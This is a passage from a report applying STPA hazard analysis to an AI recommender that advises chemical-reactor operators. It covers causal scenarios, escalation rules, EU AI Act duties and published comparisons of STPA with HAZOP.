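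Pairing a lack of knowledge with training could mislead an analyst. If the display doesn't show that the cooling has weakened, the reactor's operator may not know that the feed has to come down, and training on when to cut it would do little to help. The template describes what the operator doesn't know, but the analyst still has to find out why the operator doesn't know it.

The complacency template covers an operator who believes the automation will perform the action. That fits an operator who waits for a recommender to advise a cut, but the operator in UCA-1 would instead have to believe that the automation has already checked whether the action is safe. Embraer intends the categories to support an analysis, not to limit it.

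### Four causal chains for the reactor

The causal chains below are set on four imagined shifts at the reactor. The valve is stuck on every shift, but each operator lacks something different.

**Missing feedback.** Suppose the operator applies the advice, believing that the cooling valve will open further when the feed goes up. The temperature is steady and the valve position on the screen looks normal, so the operator has no reason to doubt this. But the valve has no position sensor, and the screen shows the commanded position because that was the only signal the designers had.

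A single reading from a valve position sensor might not have helped. At 4.0 m³/h, the valve is stuck at the opening that the temperature controller is commanding, so the measured and commanded positions agree. They differ only once the command changes and the valve doesn't follow. In a real plant the controller makes small corrections all day, so a chart of both positions over several hours would probably show the command moving while the valve stood still. A flow meter on the cooling water would have the same limitation, because both instruments measure current cooling, while UCA-1 depends on how much cooling would be available if the reactor needed more.

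The operator could also have tested the cooling by lowering the temperature target by 1 K, which makes the controller signal the valve to open wider. If the valve opened fully, the cooling would remove an extra 117 kW and lower the temperature of the contents by 1 K in a little over four minutes. If the valve was stuck, the temperature would not change. Harrington notes that people often test a system when they are unsure of its state, and that some tests are themselves hazardous. For example, raising the feed to 5.0 m³/h would also reveal the stuck valve, but that is the unsafe control action UCA-1.

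**Missing explanation.** At handover, the previous shift mentions that the cooling valve has been slow to respond. The operator believes the recommender has allowed for this, because its advice has been good for months and the message on the screen gives only the new feed rate. If the message had also shown that the new rate needs 417 kW of cooling and that the recommender assumes 450 kW is available, the operator could have compared that assumption with the report about the valve and asked for the valve to be checked.

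**Missing training.** This operator has already applied the advice, and the unsafe control action to explain is leaving the feed at 5.0 m³/h for more than 90 minutes. After 18 minutes the contents are 3 K warmer, and the display shows the valve as fully open. The operator believes the cooling is about to catch up, because the temperature has risen briefly after every earlier feed increase. The training covered feed increases only with a working valve.

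An operator can detect the fault by comparing the two readings. If the valve were really fully open, it would be removing 450 kW of heat, more than the reaction releases, and the contents would be getting cooler. Practicing with a simulated stuck valve could have taught the operator to make that comparison. In Harrington's terms, the feedback was adequate and the operator acted unsafely anyway.

**Missing escalation rule.** After half an hour, the last operator recognises that the cooling is not working. The contents have warmed by 5 K and will reach the limit in another hour. The operator believes that only the supervisor may depart from the recommended rate and that it is safe to wait for an answer. The plant's procedure is to consult the supervisor, but it does not specify how long to wait or what to do if nobody answers. The supervisor is busy with a problem elsewhere and does not call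 back.

This operator understood the reactor correctly but was mistaken about the supervisor. An escalation rule would have specified when to call, whom to call, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answered. For example, it could have required the operator to return the flow to 4.0 m³/h after ten minutes without a reply, which would have stopped the temperature rise.

Leveson and Thomas say that a human controller needs mental models of the process, the automation, the other controllers and the environment. The missing explanation led to a false belief about the automation, and the missing rule led to one about another controller. The missing feedback and the missing training both led to false beliefs about the process, although the operator on the training shift had the evidence on the screen. None of these false beliefs was about the environment, which would include an unusually hot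 day that warmed the cooling water.

### Why an explanation cannot replace feedback

The corrections are easy to confuse because each gives the operator more to base a decision on. One way to tell them apart is to apply each correction to the other shifts and check whether it still prevents the UCA there.

| What the shift lacked | Chart of measured and commanded valve positions | Assumed cooling stated with the advice | Practice with a stuck valve | Escalation rule with a deadline |
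|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes, once the command has changed | No: the display seems to confirm the assumption | Yes, if it includes testing the cooling first | No: the operator has no reason to call |
| Explanation | Only if the operator thinks to look | Yes | Only if it covers what the recommender does not measure | No: the operator has no reason to call |
| Training | Probably: the two lines separate after the increase | Unlikely: the operator still expects the cooling to catch up | Yes | Yes, if a set temperature rise triggers it |
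| Escalation rule | No: the operator already knows about the fault | No: the operator already knows about the fault | Only if the operator may act alone | Yes |

The plant is invented, and another analyst might judge some cells differently. A temperature trigger would also help on the feedback and explanation shifts, but only after the operator had committed UCA-1.

For anyone who plans to rely on explainable AI, the most important cell is the one for an explanation on the feedback shift. Suppose the recommender lists its inputs, including "cooling valve free to open". A careful operator checks that line against the display, sees a normal valve position and applies the advice with more confidence. The explanation helps the operator catch the error only if they can see the measured position, and only after the valve has failed to follow a command.

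Feedback describes the process, while an explanation describes the recommender's reasoning, including its process model. If that model is wrong, even an accurate explanation will contain the same error.

Unlike feedback, an explanation can still show the operator which reading to check before accepting a recommendation. A plant may have thousands of readings, and without a stated assumption about cooling, the operator on the explanation shift would have had no particular reason to open the valve's chart.

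### The recommender's own process model

The recommender gave the operator unsafe advice, so the analyst also has to explain why it did. The software's process model was false too, which could have happened in several ways.

The simplest cause is that the recommender treats the commanded valve position as a measurement. The display and the advice then contain the same error, and one of Harrington's prompts covers a controller who mistakes such inputs for independent evidence.

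Engineers can check a program for the assumption that its commands always work. Leveson and Thomas point out that this assumption is much harder to rule out in a person's thinking.

The 450 kW figure might also be a default value, perhaps one that an engineer measured when the plant was new and nobody has updated since. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. It starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong. A recommender that went back to its defaults after every restart could lose a correction entered by hand.

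A recommender that learned from the plant's records could be operating outside the range of its training data. If the records contain no feed rate above 4.5 m³/h, its prediction for 5.0 m³/h is an extrapolation. The software could flag this by comparing the proposed rate with the highest one on record.

The stuck valve is harder to catch. In all the records, the valve moved when the temperature controller commanded it to, so the software could not learn from them that the valve's actual position can differ from the commanded one. An automatic check for unfamiliar data would probably not help before the increase, because the feed, the temperature and the commanded position are all within their usual ranges, and no instrument measures the actual position.

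Even if the recommender's model is sound, the operator's understanding of the recommender can go out of date. Leveson and Thomas warn that suppliers can now change a system's software from outside without the human controller knowing. If an update raised the assumed cooling limit from 400 to 450 kW, the software would start proposing feed rates it used to rule out. Operators would judge those proposals by their experience of the older, more cautious version.

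### When "lack of explainability" is a cause

A lack of explanation is a cause when the analyst can identify a belief that an explanation would have changed, and can show that the operator knew, or could have learned in time, a fact that contradicted the recommender's assumption. Both conditions were met on the explanation shift, because the operator had heard about the slow valve but wrongly thought the software had allowed for it.

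On the feedback shift, nothing in front of the operator contradicted the assumption. Calling the cause "lack of explainability" would label the problem without explaining it, and would waste money if the plant then bought a more explainable recommender and left the display unchanged.

The phrase is also too vague to guide a design, because explanations differ in what they contain. Some systems rank the inputs that most influenced a recommendation. Such a ranking might have shown the reactor's operator that the product's price and the current feed rate mattered most, but it would probably have left out the cooling limit, which is a fixed number in the calculation. The plant could then truthfully call its recommender explainable, and the operator would still not have learned about the 450 kW.

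The analyst needs to examine the other causes that Letouzé and colleagues list in the same way. "Insufficient training" is useful when the analyst can say what the operator would have recognised or done after better training. "A lack of escalation rules" doesn't explain what happened on a shift when the operator had no reason to call anyone.

The description of the operator as overconfident is open to a similar objection. An operator who has seen a recommender give good advice several hundred times has good reason to trust it under the same conditions. If the valve worked every time, that record is little evidence of how the recommender performs when the valve is stuck. Before calling the trust excessive, the analyst should find out whether the operator had any way to tell that the conditions had changed.

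## Requirements for displays, training and escalation

A causal scenario helps a plant only when someone turns it into a requirement that the plant could fail to meet. "Operators must be adequately trained" is too vague, because almost any training record would satisfy it. The table below lists a safety constraint for each of the reactor's four causal chains and how an inspector can check it.

| What the shift lacked | Safety constraint | Check |
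|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The display plots the measured and commanded positions of the cooling valve on one chart, covering the last eight hours | During a shutdown, a technician holds the valve still while the command changes; an operator who was not warned finds the fault on the chart |
| Explanation | Each recommendation states how much cooling it needs, how much it assumes, and the source and date of the assumed figure | An engineer enters an outdated figure, and the message shows its date |
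| Training | Before using the recommender on shift, operators practise with wrong advice on a simulator, including a stuck valve that the display shows as open | The trainee lowers the feed before the contents have warmed by 5 K |
| Escalation rule | The operator calls the supervisor when the contents are 2 K above the forecast temperature, and lowers the feed to 4.0 m³/h after 15 minutes without an answer | The inspector compares the temperature record with the call log and the feed record |

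The chart alone would not have prevented UCA-1, because the two lines separate only after the command changes. The plant therefore also needs a constraint that the operator must not raise the feed to 5.0 m³/h until a test has shown that the cooling can remove 417 kW. The operator can test this by lowering the temperature target by 1 K, as long as the controller then commands the valve fully open. At a feed of 4.0 m³/h, 417 kW of cooling would remove 83 kW more heat than is released and cool the contents by 1 K in six minutes. If the contents take longer to cool, the cooling is too weak for the operator to follow the advice, whatever the cause.

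The recommender could enforce this constraint by withholding any feed rate that needs more cooling than the latest test demonstrated. Nobody would then have to remember the rule. But a valve can stick an hour after passing the test, so the plant would still need a way to catch the error after the feed goes up.

The explanation could read "5.0 m³/h needs 417 kW of cooling; 450 kW assumed, measured at start-up, not tested since". A real optimiser depends on many assumptions, and listing them all would make this one hard to spot. Designers could show only the assumption with the smallest margin, which here is 33 kW, or 8% of the cooling required.

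The simulator sessions need to include good advice as well as bad. Trainees who see only bad advice may learn to reject all advice, including a correct proposal to cut the feed.

### An escalation rule for the reactor

The escalation rule starts from a forecast. When the operator applies the advice, the recommender predicts the temperature of the contents over the next few hours. It assumes that the valve works, so it predicts a steady temperature. With the valve stuck, the contents warm by 10 K an hour and are 2 K above the forecast after 12 minutes. The operator then calls the shift supervisor, who has 15 minutes to answer. If no answer comes, the operator returns the feed to 4.0 m³/h at 27 minutes. By then the contents have warmed by:

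2 K + (10 K per hour × 0.25 hours) = 4.5 K

That leaves 10.5 K of the original 15 K, and the temperature stops rising. A further cut to 3.5 m³/h would return the contents to their working temperature in 54 minutes.

An ordinary high-temperature alarm gives the operator much less time than the rule does. The table compares the rule with an alarm set 12 K above the working temperature, assuming the operator calls the supervisor in both cases.

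| | Call at 2 K above forecast | Alarm at 12 K |
|---|---|---|
| Operator learns of the problem | After 12 minutes | After 72 minutes |
| Time left before the limit | 78 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Supervisor's 15 minutes run out | After 27 minutes | After 87 minutes |
| Margin left at that point | 10.5 K | 0.5 K |

An operator who cut the feed as soon as the alarm sounded would still prevent the accident, but the alarm leaves almost no time to consult anyone.

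The early trigger works because the forecast uses the recommender's mistaken assumption that the cooling can reach 450 kW. If it could, the temperature would follow the forecast, so a growing gap is evidence that the assumption is wrong. The software must keep the forecast it made when the operator applied the advice. Many forecasting programs start again from the latest reading. If this one did so every ten minutes, the contents would warm by only 1.7 K between updates, and the gap would never reach 2 K. The forecast must also include the brief temperature rise that normally follows a feed increase.

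The rule must also define what counts as an answer. A reply such as "Carry on, I'll look at it later" doesn't change the heat balance, and the supervisor may be looking at the same display as the operator, with the same misleading valve position. An answer should therefore extend the deadline only if it includes new evidence that the cooling is sufficient, such as a report from a technician who has inspected the valve.

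The fallback is also unsafe in one of the contexts examined earlier. If the valve is stuck further closed and removes only 250 kW, the contents warm by 20 K an hour at the higher feed rate. The operator calls the supervisor after 6 minutes and cuts the feed after 21, when the temperature is 8 K below the limit. At 4.0 m³/h it still rises by 10 K an hour and reaches the limit 48 minutes later. The rule therefore needs a second step, in which the operator lowers the feed to 3.0 m³/h if the temperature is still rising ten minutes after the cut. About 6 K would then remain. An alarm at 12 K would sound after 36 minutes in this context and leave only 9 minutes before the limit, which is less than the time the supervisor has to answer.

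### What the rule costs

Some triggers will be false. Suppose operators across a site apply ten feed increases a day, and one in fifty leads to a harmless 2 K rise, perhaps because a batch of feed was warm. The supervisor would get a false call every five days. If a cooling valve sticks once in two years, there would be about 146 false calls for every real one. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to weigh an AI system's false positives against the base rate of true ones in the same way. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

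Doubling the trigger to 4 K would probably remove many of the false calls. The contents would warm by 6.5 K before the feed came down, which still leaves 8.5 K of margin. The 2 K trigger may therefore be stricter than this reactor needs.

A plant could also have the operator lower the feed first and call the supervisor afterwards. The contents would then warm by only 2 K. Each false trigger would reduce the amount fed by a quarter of a cubic metre for every 15 minutes at the lower rate, which seems a small loss. Waiting for the supervisor makes more sense where the fallback is itself expensive or dangerous, as a complete stop would be here.

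Supervisors can also receive several calls at once. Unusually warm cooling water would affect every reactor on the site, and if each call took five minutes, the fourth operator would wait 20 minutes for an answer. The deadline keeps the shortage of supervisors from endangering that operator's reactor, but it reduces output somewhat.

Operators are likely to bypass a rule that is usually wrong. A supervisor tired of false calls might give standing permission to continue, so that the supervisor's silence would count as approval. Someone could also reset the forecast to clear the warning. An inspector can detect both by counting how often the temperature rose 2 K above the original forecast and comparing that count with the recorded calls and feed cuts. If managers question operators about lost production after every false trigger, operators will learn to wait a little longer.

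Automating the feed cut would make it harder to bypass, but it would create a new control action with its own UCAs. A program that "returns the feed to 4.0 m³/h" after 15 minutes would raise the feed if the operator had already cut it to 3.0, so the program must only lower the feed.

### Using what experienced operators know

Veteran operators may already have their own version of these rules. Letouzé and colleagues propose to collect such knowledge through systemic knowledge management, which means recording and sharing what people in an organisation know so that it serves the organisation's goals. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without having written it down. To draw it out, an organisation describes an event, puts it in context, analyses it and works out a solution. A committee from several disciplines then checks the result.

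Letouzé and colleagues use a French knowledge-engineering method called MASK, which represents knowledge in several kinds of model, and match these to the parts of an STPA study:

| MASK models | What they record | Where STPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and reference system | The people, flows and resources involved | Control structure |
| Task and concept | How people reason and solve problems, and which state variables they use | Process models |
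| Phenomenon, history and lineage | How the process behaves, what disturbs it and how the system has changed | Causal scenarios and the record of where each constraint came from |

In the paper's scenario of the overconfident operator, analysts would record the rules, weak warning signs and decision criteria that experienced staff use, then enter them in the STPA study as explicit constraints. The paper lists interface changes, procedures that include human validation, and targeted training as corrective actions, but does not specify any of them for this scenario.

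For the reactor, a task model might record that one veteran operator always lowers the temperature target slightly before raising the feed, and watches what happens. The matching concept would be "cooling in reserve", the variable missing from both the display and the operator's process model. An analyst who had assumed that the displayed valve position was the real one could discover the mistake by interviewing that veteran. Finding such gaps in the analyst's own model is probably the proposal's best contribution.

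Experienced operators can suggest rules that are wrong. If someone followed the prudent-sounding rule "If in doubt, stop the feed" while the valve was stuck, the contents would set solid within an hour. The committee should therefore compare each rule with the list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) before anyone makes it a constraint. Operators also have little basis for judging feed rates that nobody has run, and an optimiser may propose those rates.

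Letouzé and colleagues acknowledge that the combination requires a lot of time and skill at the start, and an organisation already mature in knowledge management and safety. Process experts, systems engineers and AI specialists have to cooperate, and someone has to keep the records current as the plant changes. Letouzé and colleagues expect these demands to hinder adoption where resources are limited or departments work in isolation, and they warn that without clear governance the analyses may be done once and never updated. A small plant might get much of the benefit by interviewing two or three senior operators before the third step of an ordinary STPA study.

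### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act places its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who supplies the system, from the deployer, who uses it. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 13 covers the information that providers must give deployers, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The guidance from CISA and its partners, including Australia's cyber security centre, deals specifically with AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes, but it is voluntary.

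| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA and partners | Left to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Instructions that state the system's limits; enough transparency to interpret its output | Operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output | Which assumption to show with each recommendation |
| Training | Competent, trained overseers who know about automation bias | Practice in checking AI output against other sensors | How to practise with wrong advice, and what counts as a pass |
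| Escalation | Power to override or stop the system; duty to suspend it and report risks | Thresholds for going back to non-AI systems | When to call, how long to wait and what to do without an answer |

**Explanation.** Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. Weak cooling is surely one of these for the reactor's recommender. But instructions usually arrive with the software, and the operator who had heard about the slow valve needed to see the 450 kW figure on the screen that day. The article requires details of the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply without showing an explanation beside each recommendation. CISA and its partners encourage owners to explore more understandable models and say it is an open question whether current explanation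 tools are adequate for operational technology.

**Training.** Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires providers to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness would have done little to help the operator whose display seemed to confirm the advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

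More practically, CISA and its partners suggest teaching staff how to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses, and what to do when the output is invalid. This check resembles the reactor's cooling test, and it depends on the plant having a sensor that measures the right thing.

**Escalation.** Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar means. Halting the reactor's recommender would leave the feed at 5.0 m³/h and the contents still warming, so the plant has to define a safe state for the process itself.

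Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that may present a risk and to inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". This escalation goes outside the plant, and its timescale has little to do with a 90-minute margin. Inside the plant, deployers remain free to organise their own resources. The Act has no specific rule requiring a second person to check industrial advice. Its one such rule is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

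CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and to add the AI's failure states to their existing safety procedures. The 2 K trigger would be one such threshold. The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, which could warn a plant before its own operators discover the problem. The guidance sets no deadline for a supervisor to answer a call and no default action if the call goes unanswered.

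### Whether the AI Act applies to the reactor

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties in these three articles do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add comparable requirements to the machinery rules by that same 2028 date.

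The Act's general duty on AI literacy is weaker than before. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Even after those dates, the reactor's recommender would probably escape the high-risk rules. The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in chemical production. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the deployer must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive for the entry to apply. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one site and unregulated at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk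 AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The meaning of "safety component" is also a difficulty. Under the omnibus, software used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or user assistance does not qualify, unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. The reactor's recommender ran exactly as written, so an engineer would say it did not fail. A court might well treat dangerous advice as a malfunction, but the wording fits broken components better than the kind of accident STPA was designed to find.

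Several draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page involve advice to operators. One system warns a grid control centre of likely outages so that the operator can switch loads in time. The Commission does not class it as high-risk because it "only enriches the decision-making options" and a false warning does not itself create an outage. An STPA analyst would also ask what happens when the warning fails to appear, or when an operator switches loads because of a false one. Another system, which detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, is classed as high-risk. A very similar system in which a human operator checks the anomalies is not classed as high-risk, even though the operator may be relying on the same faulty data.

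Chemical plants must also follow older safety standards. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that standards such as IEC 61511 require the design, analysis and validation of safety systems to include the operator's role. Whatever the recommender's status under the AI Act, engineers could use that work to examine the reactor's escalation rule, including whether a supervisor can realistically answer within 15 minutes.

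## STPA on working plants and its comparison with HAZOP

The analysis of the invented reactor began with a known flaw, a stuck valve, and showed how STPA would lead to it. Analysts at a real plant don't know the flaws in advance. Several teams have published STPA or CAST studies of real operations, and one study compares STPA directly with HAZOP. Few of these studies cover software that advises an operator.

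### A generator that started by mistake

Idaho National Laboratory, which does nuclear research for the US Department of Energy, has applied both methods to nuclear plants. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) first used CAST to re-examine an incident at a US plant, where an emergency diesel generator had started unnecessarily. These generators power safety equipment when the normal supply fails. The team wanted to look at the same facts as the utility's own investigation in another way, not to dispute that investigation.

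Contractors running a cable through an electrical cubicle opened a drawer of fuses to make room, despite a sign warning them not to. They had a list of fuses that the plant had already isolated and saw what looked like the right number on it, but that number belonged to a fuse in a different cubicle. The crew had opened such drawers before without trouble, and nobody had told them that this one was special. It was connected to the load sequencer, which brings equipment onto backup power in order, and opening it started the generator.

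The crew had evidence for their belief that the circuit was isolated. The list was accurate, but it described a different fuse, much as the reactor's display showed a command rather than the valve's actual state.

The next step in CAST is to examine why nobody higher up prevented the mistake. The senior operator who approved the isolation should have known what the cubicle did, but was short of time. The foreman briefed the crew without mentioning the drawer and had no training in the details of the job. A project manager watched the crew open the cubicle but not how they dealt with the drawer. The last review before work restarted focused on schedule delays. The plant had originally planned the job for an outage, when the affected equipment would be out of service and a slip would matter less. When delays pushed the job into normal operation, nobody raised the question of that cubicle in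 any of the reviews. Joe and colleagues suspect that each decision-maker assumed someone else would raise it.

A follow-up came closer to testing what such an analysis adds. Murray, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Data to Support Optimum Work Automation*, extended STAMP into a model of nested control loops, in which managers' decisions set the limits for the work below them. They applied it to an event involving mispositioned equipment and found that their results differed from the utility's root cause analysis. A root cause expert from the utility was "intrigued" and offered to help evaluate more cases. This is encouraging, but one expert's interest does not establish which analysis was right.

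### Requirements for nuclear maintenance

Joe and colleagues also used STPA on preventive maintenance, the routine work that keeps equipment from failing. They analysed a generic maintenance organisation, not a particular plant, and relied heavily on one team member's experience of plants around the world. From ten losses and seven hazards they derived six system-level constraints. Some are clear, such as preventing an accidental release of radiation, but one requires the plant to "operate safely, efficiently, and profitably", which an inspector would struggle to check.

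In the third step, the team departed from ordinary STPA by looking for ineffective control actions, such as a supervisor issuing an unrealistic schedule, and leaving most of the unsafe ones for later work. The team found 25 ineffective control actions and turned them into 27 design requirements for an information system to support the supervisors. Three of these requirements concern advice from software.

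In the simplest example, a supervisor authorises maintenance that conflicts with other work. The software must verify that newly scheduled work causes no such conflict. Joe and colleagues give two causal scenarios for the supervisor's mistake: either the software provides no information about the conflict, or it provides correct information that the supervisor misunderstands. The requirement covers only the first scenario, because the software could run the check correctly and still report the result in a message the supervisor misunderstands.

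Another requirement covers the case where a supervisor does not authorise maintenance before a component fails. When the software detects that the component is deteriorating, it must notify the supervisor that maintenance needs authorising. This notification is effectively a recommendation, and it could be missing, false or late. But the team's list of ineffective actions includes only supervisors' actions, not the software's.

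The software must also verify that workers have received and acknowledged a job's objectives before the job begins. This check would catch a message that never arrived, but it would not have helped the crew at the fuse drawer, who had read both the sign and the list and drawn the wrong conclusion.

The team made its most concrete finding earlier, when it drew the control structure. The drawing showed no formal communication link between a plant's permanent maintenance staff and its contractors, or between their immediate supervisors. That gap fits the generator incident well. Joe and colleagues think permanent staff would probably have heeded the sign and asked a supervisor before opening the drawer. But the same people carried out both analyses, so knowing about the incident may have helped them notice the gap.

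In these studies, AI is mainly a tool for the analysts. A program called MIRACLE sorts through condition reports, in which plant staff record problems, and looks for trends that might reveal a weak control. In 2023 it could not yet follow plant data in near real time, and the team was still comparing its results with manual sorting. The planned system would eventually suggest actions to staff as well. Joe and colleagues advise that people keep assigning actions until that ability has been developed and shown to be useful. They analysed the organisation that would receive the recommendations and left analysis of the recommender for later.

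### From steel casting to a hospital ward

In continuous casting, steelmakers pour steel through a mould and must control the level in it. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* applies STPA to this task in an operating mode called free stream, where hazards often come from interactions between several control loops rather than an isolated failure. The study's stated concern is incomplete, delayed or incorrect control actions. It covers conventional automation, so its results are of little help in understanding how an operator weighs advice.

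The ship study by Dugan and colleagues analysed advice, but at sea. Another close parallel to the reactor's recommender is a Dutch hospital system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The doctor decides what to do with the alert. *From Silos to Systems* reports this and two other STPA case studies of AI, and uses all three to develop PHASE, a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems.

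How the alert is modelled depends on the hospital's rules. It is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the researchers model the software as a controller, even though everyone still calls it decision support. A plant can likewise turn its recommender into a controller without changing the software, for instance by asking operators to justify every rejection. The analyst would then have to redraw the control structure.

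The sepsis case also shows why testing the model alone is not enough. Even if an audit finds the model's accuracy acceptable, a doctor who does not understand the reason for an alert could order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. To trace such an error, the analyst checks whether the data team left something out, the model learned badly, or the doctor misread the alert. Two of these faults can combine to cause harm that neither would have caused alone.

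The other cases were an insulin pump that adjusts doses without human approval and a set of image generators used by artists. Across the three cases, the researchers needed to change little in the third step of STPA. They changed the first step more, widening the losses to include those such as loss of privacy and creativity. In the fourth step, they added a kind of causal scenario in which the software's abilities change after the analysis, through retraining, an update or a new use, and the safeguards do not keep up.

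One researcher carried out all three analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with specialists, and had co-authors review the results. The study is good evidence that an analyst can use STPA on AI advice. It did not measure whether patients or users were safer afterwards.

### The fertiliser plant

The process industry has used HAZOP for about 60 years, so a plant manager will reasonably want to know what STPA finds that HAZOP does not. In 2022, Jamal and colleagues published a comparison of the two methods from a fertiliser plant. Leveson describes it in her 2026 paper and considers it the most scientific comparison.

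The part of the plant studied removes carbon dioxide from a gas stream and is controlled by both people and automation. Before the plant went into operation, a multidisciplinary team whose leaders had decades of experience did a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it for omissions. The team also used a technique similar to layers of protection analysis, which examines whether there are enough independent safeguards to keep a fault from causing an accident. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, most of which concerned interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

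The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributor was a valve that supplied seal gas, which keeps process gas from leaking out around a machine's moving parts. The valve needed to close whenever the methanator (a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane) shut itself down. None of the 436 actions included that requirement.

A separate team then did an STPA of the same system without knowing about the fire. Like the HAZOP team, it included people with more than ten years' experience of their method, and it saw only general design information from before the plant started up. Its members knew the process less well than the HAZOP team did. They could ask questions that arose from the analysis, but the answers had to come from the same early material. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half as much time. If time was measured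 in days spent rather than hours of labour, the STPA took less than a quarter of the work.

The STPA anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant later adopted. According to Leveson, the STPA's recommendations would have prevented the incident.

She doesn't explain how the team identified the valve, but the two methods suggest a likely explanation. A HAZOP team looking at the seal-gas line asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. Seal gas flowing at its normal rate is not a deviation, so nothing prompts the team to ask whether it should have stopped. An STPA analyst takes the command "close the seal-gas valve" and looks for contexts in which failing to give it would be dangerous, such as when the methanator has tripped. The UCA is then "the controller does not close the seal-gas valve when the methanator has tripped", and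 the missing requirement is that the controller must close the valve in that context.

Both methods found physical problems such as a blocked or failed valve. They differed mainly on the automation and the people working with it. The HAZOP had not adequately covered missing or unsafe logic, missing feedback, or potentially conflicting commands from different controllers. For example, a single condition might trigger an automatic trip downstream and also lead an operator to open a valve by hand. The HAZOP also had not adequately covered operators' wrong assumptions about the automation. If an automatic trip works in every case except one, operators can easily assume that it always works. Leveson does not mention a recommender at this plant, but its operators faced a similar difficulty because they had to know what the automation would do.

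### How much one plant can prove

The comparison covers one system and one incident, and it favours STPA because the plant became a test case after a HAZOP had missed something there. When a HAZOP finds a flaw, the plant usually corrects it, so there is no later fire for researchers to study. A fairer experiment would also include flaws that HAZOP found and STPA might have missed, and would have several teams apply both methods.

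Only one team used each method, so a reader also can't tell whether the results came from the method or the people. The STPA team may have had a member who was good at spotting trips. Leveson gives the number of actions from the HAZOP but not from the STPA, so it's unclear how many of the STPA team's other recommendations were worth acting on.

John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also co-wrote the fertiliser study. His involvement is a reason to have the study repeated by people with no stake in the result, but the missed valve is a matter of record and shouldn't be dismissed because of it. Leveson asks for more comparisons, including comparisons of cost. She points out that many earlier studies were unfair to STPA because they compared expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA.

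The *STPA Handbook* states that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more. The method's own developers reported this perfect record, so it needs outside confirmation.

The time saving is the least certain part of the result. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart derived safety requirements for software. Those who used STPA did better than those who used two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, but they took longer. The experiment did not include HAZOP, and students work differently from experts with a decade of practice. A team using STPA for the first time at a plant is probably closer to the students than to those experts.

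The fertiliser study is a good reason to do an STPA as well as a HAZOP on a plant with a lot of automation. The study is too small to justify dropping the HAZOP, which produced useful results of its own.

### Results that depend on the analyst

Critics of STPA can fairly object that two analysts may study the same plant and identify different hazards. The PHASE researchers accept this. An analyst makes assumptions, simplifies and decides what to include. STPA lets the analyst draw people and software in one diagram, but the analyst can also leave some of them out.

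Much of the variation begins with the control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts with different perspectives draw it differently, and that the rest of the analysis depends on it. To reduce this variation, the paper proposes a fixed series of modelling steps and a minimum set of UCAs and causes to consider. The researchers found that the steps made them go back to their source material and check details, but they did not test whether separate analysts then agreed.

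The existing tests are only partly relevant. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts spend a total of 180 hours using three methods of investigating accidents. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though significantly higher between analysts using CAST than between those using AcciMap or AcciNet. CAST shares its theory with STPA, but agreement is probably easier with CAST because its users start from a known accident, while STPA users have to imagine one.

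In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme tested STPA against three other methods on an imaginary workplace. They scored each result against a benchmark analysis. STPA identified the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have scored well just because it had the best analyst. The fertiliser plant study has the same problem in a less clear-cut form.

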